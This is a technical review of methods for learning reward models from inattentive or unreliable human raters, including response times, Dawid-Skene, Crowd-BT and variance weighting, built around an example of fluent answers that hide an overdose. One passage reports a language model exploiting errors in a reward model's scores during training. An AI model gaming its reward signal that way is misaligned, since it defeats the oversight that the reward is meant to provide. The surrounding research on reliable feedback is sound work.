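The analysis divides the variation in log odds into a part that some set of scores could produce and a cyclic remainder. The cyclic share is 31% in the three-output example and was 4.2% in the Arena data. Random voting noise also creates some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the Bradley-Terry model was exactly right. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

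The result is evidence against summarizing each model with a single score, but weaker evidence that voters were inattentive. The votes pool many people and kinds of prompt. If one model is better at coding and another at poetry, and the mix of prompts differs between pairs, cycles can appear even if every voter reads carefully. The size of the effect also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and also including pairs with fewer votes made the excess statistically insignificant. Xing suggests that the ties dilute the signal. The misfit was small in any case, roughly 0.001 bits per comparison after correcting for noise.

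The test would be little use for the 20 dangerous pairs because it needs many votes on the same items in overlapping pairs, which reward modelling datasets rarely contain. It would also miss a consistent preference for length or fluency. If raters give each answer a fixed bonus for its length, the bonuses add up just as real rewards do, and the reward model learns them too.

### What response times add

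In Xing's other case study, the true gap was known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The gap between the bars ranged from zero to three steps, and the researchers recorded each person's choice, response time and eye movements.

Some people were much more sensitive to the gap than others. The slope relating the gap to the log odds, the equivalent of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the gap was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, which is small but far more than the choice carried. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. They also tended to choose the bar they had looked at for longer, though they may have looked at it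 longer because they already favored it.

Psychologists often explain this pattern with the drift-diffusion model. A person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a boundary on one side or the other, and then chooses that side. A large gap moves the total quickly, and a careful person sets the boundaries further out. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that matter here:

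P(A preferred to B) = σ(2 × boundary × gap)

average time = boundary × tanh(boundary × gap) / gap

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with twice the boundary in place of β, so the pair with a gap of 0.2 and a β of 1 has a boundary of 0.5, and the pair with a gap of 2 and a β of 0.1 has a boundary of 0.05. Both produce 55% splits, but their average deliberation times are 0.25 and 0.0025 in the model's units. If the careful raters deliberated for 25 seconds, the hasty ones would take a quarter of a second.

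Combining the two measurements separates the gap from the boundary. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice equals tanh(boundary × gap), so taking its inverse tanh gives boundary × gap. The average choice divided by the average time equals gap / boundary. Multiplying this ratio by the product boundary × gap gives the gap squared, which is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the first pair and 0.1 × 40 = 4 for the second.

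With only 20 labels, however, the developer can learn more about effort than about quality from the times. Even if the developer could work out the boundary exactly from the times, an estimate of the gap from the choices would have a standard error of about 0.45 for the careful raters and 4.5 for the hasty ones, and the latter is more than twice the true gap. The developer would learn that the hasty labels are nearly useless, but not which answer deserves the higher score.

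A more basic limitation is that the calculation assumes inattentive raters stop early. A rater may instead spend a long time on the wrong details, so that evidence about the dangerous dose accumulates slowly. If β slows the evidence without changing the boundary, response times also depend only on β × gap, and the two pairs look identical again. The bars experiment shows only that people slow down when a visible difference is small, so it doesn't establish Xing's claim that response times contain the information a developer needs to tell a near-tie from a hidden difference.

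The table shows how a developer might read times and choices together. Each cell has more than one explanation.

| | Raters mostly agree | Raters split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Fast answers | A large, visible gap, or a shared default | Little attention |
| Slow answers | A smaller gap that careful raters can see | Outputs of similar quality, or a hidden difference |

### Response times in preference learning

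Most machine learning research on response times uses them to learn faster from people who are paying attention. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combined choices and response times in a system that selects its own questions. Sawarni and colleagues extended the idea to data that a developer has already collected. Their method needs an estimate of the expected response time for each pair, and they designed the training loss so that small errors in this estimate have little effect on the learned rewards. The method outperformed learning from choices alone in synthetic and partly synthetic tests, including one with images. In theory, the gain is largest when one option is so much better that nearly everyone picks it, because the choices then give little information about how much better it is. The main analysis treats the boundary as known and equal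 for everyone, so it does not address raters who vary in how carefully they read.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that a model cannot always adapt to a new kind of person from choices alone, and that adding response times solves this problem. The paper also assumes a fixed boundary.

The method in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) works when the boundary is unknown, provided that all raters share it. It estimates the boundary mainly from the fastest responses and then recovers the group's average preference, even if each anonymous person answers only once. The researchers tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preferences had a similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match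 in direction. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, so there was little room for improvement on this task.

The method assumes that all raters share the same boundary, which is a serious weakness when some raters are inattentive. Echenique and colleagues prove that, if boundaries differ, the method's estimate converges to the lowest boundary in the group. A few people who click without reading could therefore make the method treat everyone as equally hasty.

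*ResponseRank* uses response times to rank each annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, assuming that people decide faster when they have a clear favourite. It compares each person only with themselves to avoid confusing slow readers with uncertain ones. With simulated times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but it performed poorly with real times from 227 crowdworkers in the MultiPref dataset.

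One likely reason is that the recorded times included the time crowdworkers spent rating several qualities and justifying their answers, as well as making the choice. With text, long answers also take longer to read, whether or not the choice is difficult. And a method that equates speed with strong preference will mistake a quick, careless click for a strong preference.

Agreement between annotators was a better signal than how strongly they said they felt. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Asking people how strongly they felt raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But an even split doesn't establish that raters are indifferent, since they also split evenly when they can't see an important difference.

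### Several labels from the same person

A nearly even split can also hide strong disagreement. If 55% of anonymous raters choose A over B, everyone may slightly prefer A and choose it 55% of the time. Or 60% of people might choose A 90% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer B and choose A only 2.5% of the time. That also comes to 55%, but the average reward gap (A minus B) in this second case is −0.15, so B is better on average.

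Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices when people's tastes differ in this way. They also show that the usual statistical methods cannot estimate how much the reward gaps vary between people. Collecting more labels does not help, because different populations can produce exactly the same choices.

Two labels from the same person reveal some of what is missing. If everyone chooses A 55% of the time, one person asked twice will choose A both times in 0.55² = 30% of cases. In the divided group, the figure is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.025² = 49%. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, the first label gives the average of p and the pair of labels gives the average of p². Then

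variance of p = average of p² − (average of p)².

Shirali and colleagues convert this into an approximate variance of the reward gaps and use it to adjust the training formula. Their method trains a model on different questions answered by the same person, then uses that model to predict what would happen if a question were repeated, so a developer doesn't have to ask everyone the same question twice.

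Repeated labels can therefore separate people who disagree from people who have no firm opinion, but not a close pair from a larger difference hidden by inattention. If everyone has a gap of 0.2 and a β of 1, or everyone has a gap of 2 and a β of 0.1, each person chooses the better answer 55% of the time and, when asked twice, chooses it both times 30% of the time. Knowing who gave each label also makes it possible to estimate a rater's accuracy from their other answers, but that works for rare outputs only if the rater is similarly attentive to them.

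Shirali and colleagues also tested the case where the developer knows every type of person's preferences. They simulated three types who preferred long, medium or short text, and trained reward models on chatbot conversations. With anonymous labels, the reward model matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. This rose to 93.9% when they used only labels on which all three types agreed. In the simulation, they could keep drawing labels for each pair until the three types agreed. A developer with 20 real ratings could not do this, and discarding every disagreement might leave almost no data.

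### Two quality thresholds for each output

Raters can also judge outputs one at a time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use this kind of judgement to separate an output's average quality from the disagreement about it. Their reward model gives each output a mean r and a spread s, which describe a bell curve of how much different people value it. The probability of preferring A to B is

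P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers. Means of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1 predict that A wins 76% of the time, and so do means of 2 and 0 with spreads of 2.

The solution is to ask whether each output reaches two fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "good". Call the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₂ the higher, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the output reaches them. Converting each probability to a position on the standard bell curve gives z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), and the model implies

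r − τ₁ = s × z₁ and r − τ₂ = s × z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r, which leaves

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

For example, the thresholds might be 0 and 1. If 84% of people find an output acceptable and 50% find it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the spread are both 1. If only 69% find it acceptable and 50% still find it good, z₁ falls to 0.5. The mean is still 1, but the spread is 2. One threshold would not be enough to find both the mean and the spread, because it provides only one equation.

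Fang and colleagues based the threshold labels in their experiments on model scores instead of new human ratings. They scored the outputs with Skywork, an existing reward model, or with one of two DeepSeek-V4 language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. They then trained reward models on four datasets in which several people or AI judges had compared each pair of outputs.

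The results below are for a three-billion-parameter model and the smaller DeepSeek judge. RewardBench and PPE-P both test whether a reward model picks the preferred answer.

| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 61.4% |

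The gains on RewardBench are substantial, while those on PPE-P are small or absent. A model with means and spreads but no thresholds performed about as well as the Bradley-Terry model, which suggests the extra labels produced the gains. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge passed on by the judges, since the models without thresholds were not trained on the judges' scores.

Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to select the best of several answers and to train a small language model. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth, and these were higher for answers selected with the two-threshold versions than for those selected with the alternatives. Penalising answers with a large spread improved selection further. Training was stable with the two-threshold versions, but with the version without thresholds, the language model came to exploit errors in the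 reward model's scores.

The method targets disagreement, but inattentive raters can produce ratings that look like disagreement. Suppose 84% of careful raters would call an output at least acceptable and 16% would call it good, which gives a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. If only 40% of raters read the output and the rest flip a coin, those percentages become 64% and 36%. The formula then gives the same mean but a spread of 1.43, which wrongly suggests strong disagreement about an output that most raters didn't read. Using a model as the judge avoids this problem, but a judge that misses the tenfold overdose will label the dangerous answer "good", and the reward model will learn from that label.

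## How can the reliability of a rater be estimated on rare outputs?

If a developer can't tell from a label whether the rater read both answers, they can look at how the same rater answered other questions. This works well when the rater has answered hundreds of similar questions, but badly for the 20 dangerous pairs, because each rater will have seen only one or two of them.

### Gold questions, repeats and agreement

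A gold question is a rating task whose correct answer the developer already knows. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes testing workers on such questions as the default approach on many labelling platforms. A worker's score is easy to interpret when the answer is beyond dispute, as it is for a tenfold overdose, but harder to interpret for much preference data, where careful people disagree.

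Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse what happens when an expert labels some of a rater's pairs and the developer counts how often the two agree. If the rater has attention rate a and otherwise flips a coin, then

P(rater agrees with expert) = 0.5 + 0.5 × a × c.

Here c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert favor the same answers. It is the average of 4 × (p − 0.5) × (p_expert − 0.5), where p and p_expert are the probabilities that a careful rater and the expert choose the first answer. If both choose the safe answer 90% of the time, c is 0.64. A fully attentive rater will then agree with the expert on 82% of pairs, and a rater with an attention rate of 0.4 will agree on 63%. If both choose it only 60% of the time, those figures fall to 52% and 51%, so the check is almost useless for telling the two raters apart.

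The researchers estimated how many checked labels it would take to tell a fully attentive rater from one who falls below a set standard. On three of four preference datasets, it would take 100 to 500 labels per rater, even for an ideal checker who knew the true preference probabilities. It would take far fewer on the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. The researchers point out that a company that can pay for this much expert time could hire the experts to do the rating.

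Repeated questions avoid the need for an expert. The developer shows a rater the same pair twice and checks whether the answers match. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the formula

P(same answer twice) = 0.5 + 0.5 × a × (1 − δ),

where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. This check doesn't penalise anyone for unusual tastes, but it rewards defaults. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. The distracted raters in the running example, who choose the fluent answer 80% of the time, would repeat themselves on 68% of pairs. With δ at zero, the formula would give them an attention rate of 0.36, although they evaluate nothing.

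Agreement with other raters is the easiest evidence to collect, since it needs no special questions. Most statistical work on rater reliability starts from it.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. *DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset that used it to combine judgements about whether people looked bored or confused, sets it out in four steps:

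1. Use everyone's labels to estimate the correct answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate each rater's error rate.
3. Estimate the correct answers again, giving more influence to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo compare the same 100 pairs. They are unanimous on 39, Ana disagrees with the other two on 15, Ben on 19 and Cleo on 27. Measured against the majority, their accuracies are 0.85, 0.81 and 0.73. In the third step, each vote contributes

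log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

to the log odds of the answer it supports, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. On the pairs where Ana stands alone, the first recalculation gives her a 33% chance of being right. This changes everyone's accuracy, which changes the probabilities again. The estimates eventually settle at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. Ana's vote is now worth 2.20, more than Ben's 0.85 and Cleo's 0.41 together, and her chance of being right when she stands alone is 72%.

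The method can do this because it assumes the raters make mistakes independently. If so, they agree more often than they would by chance only because they are all responding to the right answer. Ana agrees with Ben on 66 pairs and with Cleo on 58, while Ben and Cleo agree on 54, so Ana must be the most accurate.

The full Dawid-Skene model gives each rater a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, with a row for each possible true answer. A simpler version, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) calls the one-coin model, gives each rater a single accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives the steps for a version with two accuracies for each rater, one for when the true answer is yes and one for when it is no.

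*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that classified programmers' comments, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. Such labels are especially important with only two raters because, on yes-or-no questions in the one-coin model, two raters give a single agreement rate, which is not enough to work out both accuracies. A typical preference dataset has only one rater per pair, so any evidence of agreement must come through the reward model, by comparing a rater's label with scores learned from other people's labels on similar outputs.

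### Difficult items and pairwise comparisons

The one-coin model assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every question. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, relaxed this in 2009 with a model called GLAD:

log odds of a correct label = rater's ability × item's ease.

The algorithm alternates as before, but also estimates how easy each item is. A developer can fix the answers to any gold questions, which helps constrain the other estimates. In one test, 20 online workers judged whether 160 photographed smiles showed real enjoyment. GLAD agreed with experts on 78% of the images, while majority voting agreed with them on 72%.

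In a simulation where half of 1,000 images were hard, GLAD got 4.5% wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. Good raters were right on 95% of the hard images and bad raters on 54%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but majority voting would almost never be wrong with that many good raters. The reported error rates make sense only if the ratio was 1 to 25, so the simulation would test whether a method can find a few experts among many people who were nearly guessing.

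GLAD cannot represent a question that most competent raters get wrong, which matters when flaws are hidden. In the model, the accuracy of any rater with positive ability falls towards 50% as an item gets harder, but never below it. If four in five raters miss an overdose in a fluent answer, GLAD will tend to infer that the fluent answer was better and that the question was fairly easy.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought rater reliability into the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a probability q of reporting the true preference:

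P(A preferred to B) = q × σ(reward gap) + (1 − q) × σ(−reward gap).

A rater with q = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At q = 0.5 the labels have no effect on the scores. Below 0.5 the method reverses the labels, so those from someone who misunderstood the instructions can still be used. Above 0.5, this is the coin-flip model of inattention with a separate attention rate for each rater, a = 2q − 1, so an attention rate of 0.4 corresponds to a q of 0.7.

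Crowd-BT discounts some labels more than others. Suppose that the reward model, having learned from common outputs, gives the fluent answer a 90% chance of winning, and a rater with a q of 0.7 chooses the safe one. In the ordinary model this label would push the scores with a force of 0.9. In Crowd-BT the force is

(2q − 1) × 0.9 × 0.1 / P(this label) = 0.4 × 0.09 / 0.34 = 0.11.

The influence of a vote for the fluent answer would fall only by about half, from 0.10 to 0.05. The method therefore reduces the influence of labels most when they contradict the current scores. This is sensible for common outputs, where a surprising label is probably a mistake, but a surprising label on a rare output may be the only evidence that the extrapolated value is wrong.

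*RE-PO* (2025) applies the same idea to training language models, weighting each label by the probability that it is correct. Under Crowd-BT's formula, the surprising vote for the safe answer has a 21% chance of being correct if the rater's q is 0.7, and a 68% chance if it is 0.95. The weight of that vote therefore depends largely on the developer's estimate of q.

Recent work often multiplies the reward gap by a rater-specific number, as in Xing's attention multiplier. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) presents this formula alongside Crowd-BT's. Shejole and colleagues allow values from −1, for a rater who reverses every preference, to 1. As with Xing's multiplier, the labels don't determine the number's absolute size, so Shejole and colleagues fix the scale of the rewards by convention. The fitted numbers therefore rank the raters but don't show whether the best of them paid full attention.

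Researchers tested eight methods on two real datasets. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and the best reliability model 79.2%. Workers who failed gold questions had already been removed, which may explain the tiny gain. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read, and a reliability model called Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.0%. The benefit was much clearer when the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce. However, these spammers behaved the same way on every question, unlike a person who reads ordinary pairs and skims strange ones.

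The methods also need enough labels from each rater. In a simulation with 25,000 comparisons, Shejole and colleagues increased the number of raters from 500 to 8,000, which cut the average from 50 comparisons each to about three. Every method got worse, and Crowd-BT deteriorated much faster than their own. Raters would usually give fewer than three labels each on rare outputs.

None of these formulas represents a rater who leans towards the fluent answer without reading. FactorBT, a 2019 method that Shejole and colleagues include in their tests, replaces the coin flip with a default that depends on listed features, such as position on the screen. It could describe the raters who bring the safe answer down to 48%, but only if the developer knew to list fluency as a feature and had other pairs where the more fluent answer wasn't also the better one.

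### Users who rate their own conversations

Chatbot companies can also ask their users to rate outputs. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and lets the user pick one. The person who asked an obscure question may be the best judge of the answers, but has no reason to read them carefully, and the company can't insert gold questions into the user's conversation.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer a fraction μ of the time, a user with attention rate a will choose it with probability

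0.5 + a × (μ − 0.5).

Suppose a careful user picks the stronger model 74% of the time (μ = 0.74) and a given user picks it 62% of the time. These rates exceed one half by 0.24 and 0.12, so the given user's estimated attention rate is 0.12/0.24 = 0.5. The calculation does not use the content of the questions or answers.

One user's choices give only a noisy estimate of how often that user pays attention. With 50 choices, the standard error is about 0.29, so the true rate could be almost anything. A larger gap between the models would reduce the error. If μ were 0.98, the standard error for a half-attentive user would be about 0.13. Cai and Li therefore first estimate how attention varies across all users, then combine that with each user's own choices, in alternating steps like those of Dawid-Skene. They keep either the users who are probably above a chosen standard or the top 80%.

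The method can't estimate both μ and attention from users' choices alone. Users will choose the stronger model 60% of the time if μ is 0.6 and everyone pays full attention, but also if μ is 1 and everyone has an attention rate of 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ separately by having experts label a few tens of comparisons. Their experiments used 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, and a reward model stood in for an attentive person, so the filter hasn't yet been shown to work on real inattention.

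The method also assumes that each user is equally attentive to every prompt and asks a typical mix of questions. Cai and Li acknowledge both limits, expecting people to read long, detailed answers less carefully and noting that μ may differ between subjects. The method could therefore be unfair to the users who know most about rare outputs. Someone who asks only about veterinary anaesthesia, where the two models happen to be equally good, will choose each model about half the time however carefully they read, and the method will class them as inattentive. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look very attentive.

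### Carrying accuracy over from common outputs

A reliability score based on a random sample of questions mostly measures performance on common outputs. If a rater in the running example gets 90% of the 980 ordinary pairs right but only 48% of the 20 dangerous ones, the rater's overall accuracy is 89.2%. That could not be distinguished from 90% with any realistic number of gold questions, and a random set of 50 would contain only one dangerous pair on average.

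The experiments on effort and rare targets suggest that attention may drop on unusual material. A rater's skill can also differ between common and rare items, since checking a dose takes knowledge that choosing the clearer explanation doesn't. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) found both advantages and pitfalls in Dawid-Skene compared with majority voting, and voting can win when skill is uneven. Suppose one rater is right on 95% of common pairs but guesses on medical ones, while two others are right 70% of the time on both. Weights based on common pairs give the first rater 2.94 and the other two 0.85 each, so the first rater decides every medical pair and is right half the time. A simple majority would be right 70% of the time.

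The opposite policy, judging people only by their record on rare outputs, leaves very little data. Partial pooling is a compromise. The developer starts with an expectation based on common outputs and lets the rare results pull the estimate away from it. In the usual version, the expectation is a Beta distribution, written Beta(s, f), which acts like s earlier successes and f earlier failures. After k correct answers to n rare gold questions,

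estimated accuracy = (s + k) / (s + f + n).

A rater might be right 90% of the time on common outputs but answer only 2 of 5 rare gold questions correctly. The priors Beta(18, 2) and Beta(4.5, 0.5) both have a mean of 0.9, but the first counts as much as 20 rare questions and the second as much as five. The last column shows the value of this rater's vote in the Dawid-Skene calculation.

| Assumed similarity of common and rare tasks | Estimated accuracy on rare outputs | Value of a vote |
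|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| High, Beta(18, 2) | 20 / 25 = 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Moderate, Beta(4.5, 0.5) | 6.5 / 10 = 0.65 | 0.62 |
| None, rare questions only | 2 / 5 = 0.40 | −0.41 |

The rater's answers are the same in every row, but the assumed similarity of the tasks determines whether the vote counts heavily, a little, or as evidence for the opposite answer. Treating it as evidence for the opposite answer would be reckless, because someone flipping a coin gets two or fewer out of five right half the time.

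The developer can learn something from other raters about how similar accuracy is on rare and common outputs. If the two were the same, fewer than 1% of raters with 90% accuracy on common outputs would score two or less out of five on rare ones. The share would be 1.8% under a Beta(18, 2) prior and 4.2% under a Beta(4.5, 0.5) prior, or about four and eight people in a team of 200. Even a large team would therefore give only weak evidence about which prior to use.

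However, a large team's answers give good evidence about the team's average. If 200 raters answer five rare gold questions each and get 60% right overall, then 0.9 was the wrong prior average for any of them. With a prior average of 0.6, the same rater's estimate is 0.56 if the prior counts as 20 questions and 0.50 if it counts as five, so the strength of the prior now hardly matters. A developer with few gold questions per person may learn more by correcting its estimate of the team's average than by ranking the team's members.

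*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare, similarly uses each clinician's answers to all the questions to smooth the labels on each one. It does this by adding parameters for each clinician to a Bradley-Terry model. The aim was to avoid overfitting the few labels on a single question without erasing real differences between clinicians.

### When the attentive rater is outvoted

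Suppose the developer pays five people to rate every pair. On a dangerous pair, each notices the hidden flaw with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and chooses the fluent answer otherwise. At least one person notices the flaw in 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of cases, but a majority notices it in only 16%. In the 67% of cases between these, one or two people notice the flaw and the other raters outvote them.

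If five raters each independently notice a flaw 30% of the time, any method that scores them against the majority will penalise the wrong raters. A rater who notices the flaw will be in the majority only if at least two of the other four notice it too, which happens 35% of the time. The method therefore marks 65% of correct votes as errors and 92% of missed flaws as correct. If one of the five read every pair perfectly and the rest still noticed flaws 30% of the time, the perfect reader would agree with the majority on 35% of the dangerous pairs, and each of the others would agree with it on 75%.

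Repeating the Dawid-Skene steps on these pairs doesn't fix the problem, because five raters who are each right 30% of the time produce the same pattern of votes as five who are each right 70% of the time, if every correct answer is reversed. Both explanations fit the votes equally well, so the result depends on the starting point. Dawid-Skene starts from the majority vote, and Crowd-BT starts by treating every rater as reliable. Those starting points are reasonable on most data, but here they lead to the wrong explanation.

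Adding the common pairs makes the raters look more trustworthy without improving the votes on dangerous pairs. It also breaks the usual independence assumption, which *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) states as each labeller acting independently, with a fixed accuracy that doesn't depend on the true label. Suppose five raters are each right 90% of the time on 980 ordinary pairs and 30% of the time on 20 dangerous ones. Their overall error rate is 11.2%. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on 0.112⁵ of the pairs, or about 0.02 pairs in 1,000. They would actually all be wrong on about 3.4, roughly 190 times as many, because a hidden flaw misleads everyone at once. A model that assumes independence will give odds of about 500 to 1 in favour of the dangerous answer when four of the five raters vote for it.

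If gold questions are chosen by rater agreement, their answers can repeat the raters' mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without experts could treat a pair as gold if more than ten people have rated it and at least 90% of them agree. With 11 raters who each notice a hidden flaw 30% of the time, about 11% of the dangerous pairs would pass that test with the wrong answer, and almost none with the right one. The developer would then be identifying careless raters with gold questions that include these wrong answers.

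One technique for finding experts in a crowd groups several questions into a "hyper question" and takes a vote on the whole set of answers. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes it as a response to crowds in which a few experts are outnumbered by many people answering at random. Experts tend to give identical sets of answers, while random answers vary. The method fails when distracted raters share a default, because they also give identical answers. For a set of three dangerous pairs, each of the five raters has a 34% chance of choosing the fluent answer every time and a 3% chance of catching all three flaws.

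### Giving the minority a hearing

The developer can send disagreements to an expert. In the five-rater example, reviewing every pair without a unanimous vote would send the expert about 17 of the 20 dangerous pairs, along with about 400 ordinary ones. If the developer knows which pairs involve medical advice, and there are 100 of them including the 20 dangerous ones, the expert has to review only the 50 or so that lack a unanimous vote. Scoring raters against the expert's verdicts also credits those who noticed the flaws. The expert won't see the three or so dangerous pairs where everyone chose the fluent answer unless the developer also sends a sample of unanimous votes.

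Another option is to ask each rater directly whether an answer contains a dangerous error, and to use the version of Dawid-Skene with separate error rates for yes and no. Suppose raters catch 30% of such errors and raise false alarms on 2% of sound answers. A yes is then 15 times as likely for a dangerous answer as for a sound one, while a no is about 0.7 times as likely. If 2% of answers are dangerous, one yes out of five raises the probability to 7%, and two raise it to 63%. These error rates have to come from gold questions that include real hidden errors, because estimates based on the majority would treat an error that most raters missed as a sound answer.

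Some models drop the independence assumption. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (2025) allows for correlation and uses a trained classifier to reduce the number of experts needed to label each item. It predicts the experts' majority vote, which its hospital example treats as the truth, so it can reduce labeling costs and overconfidence but can't detect when the majority is wrong.

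Other methods let reliability vary with the question. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about emotions, estimates a separate reliability for each rater on each kind of judgement, with a Beta prior to steady the estimates where data are sparse. The paper warns that the result is a model's estimate and not an independent measure of accuracy. Xu, Ye and colleagues give each comparison its own probability that outside factors reversed the rater's intended label. A developer could use either approach to trust the same person less on long medical answers than on recipes, but couldn't determine how much less from the choices alone.

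*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula in the reward model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match what they value, given limits on their knowledge, time and judgement. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. This approach addresses cases where a developer can predict that raters will miss an error, but it needs a good prediction of what each rater can judge.

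*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling what raters believe about the outputs they rate. A rater who chose the fluent answer probably thought that its dose was correct. If so, the label shows that the rater prefers fluent advice to plain advice when both are safe, but it isn't evidence that they favour the overdose. The paper also analyses when a rater's values remain ambiguous even with a model of their beliefs. For the 20 pairs, the developer would still have to know which raters had noticed the dose.

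## How does weighting by variance work, and what does it leave uncorrected?

Once a developer has estimated how reliable each rater is, they have to decide how much each rating should count. For numerical ratings, such as scores out of 100, the standard rule is inverse-variance weighting, which gives each rating a weight of one divided by the variance of its error. No other weighted average is more precise if the errors are random, but the rule can do worse than a plain average if raters err in the same direction.

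### The rule for numerical ratings

Suppose three raters score the same output. Each score is the output's true value plus a random error, and the errors have variances of 1, 4 and 9. A weighted average whose weights add up to 1 has the variance

w₁² × 1 + w₂² × 4 + w₃² × 9.

Giving a rater slightly more weight raises this total at a rate of 2 × weight × variance. If that rate were higher for one rater than for another, moving some weight from the first to the second would lower the total. The total is therefore lowest when weight × variance is the same for every rater, which makes each weight proportional to 1/variance. Here the values of 1/variance are 1, 0.25 and 0.11, which add up to 1.36, so the weights are 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08. The variance of the weighted average is 1/1.36 = 0.73.

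Equal weights would give a variance of (1 + 4 + 9)/9 = 1.56, which is worse than using the best rater alone. The worst rater is still worth keeping, because dropping them would raise the lowest possible variance to 0.80.

The rule assumes errors are unbiased. Suppose the steadiest rater judges by style and always scores a fluent but dangerous answer 3 points too high. That rater has 73% of the weight, so the average ends up 2.2 points too high, compared with 1 point under equal weights. A consistent bias adds nothing to a rater's variance, so a biased rater can still get the most weight.

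Weighting by variance also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If two raters have error variances of 1 and 4 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the noisier rater's error is the other's error plus extra noise. The best weight for the noisier rater is therefore zero. The usual formula still gives that rater 20% of the weight, which raises the variance of the average from 1 to 1.12.

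Finally, the developer has to know the raters' variances, but on rare outputs even three ratings per person would be a lot. If errors are normally distributed, a rater's variance estimated from three ratings has about a 10% chance of being less than a tenth of the true figure. That rater's scores would then get more than ten times the weight they should, relative to everyone else's.

### Noisy raters and ambiguous items

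Video engineers use this kind of weighting because they need people's ratings to train programs that predict picture quality. Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, separate noise that comes from the rater from noise that comes from the material:

score = true quality + rater's bias + rater's random error + content's random error.

The variance of a rater's random errors is their inconsistency. The variance that comes from the content is its ambiguity, since some scenes are hard for anyone to rate. The estimated quality of a video is the weighted average of its scores, after subtracting each rater's bias, with

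w = 1 / (inconsistency + ambiguity).

As in the Dawid-Skene method, the algorithm adjusts all the estimates in turn until they settle, here starting from plain averages.

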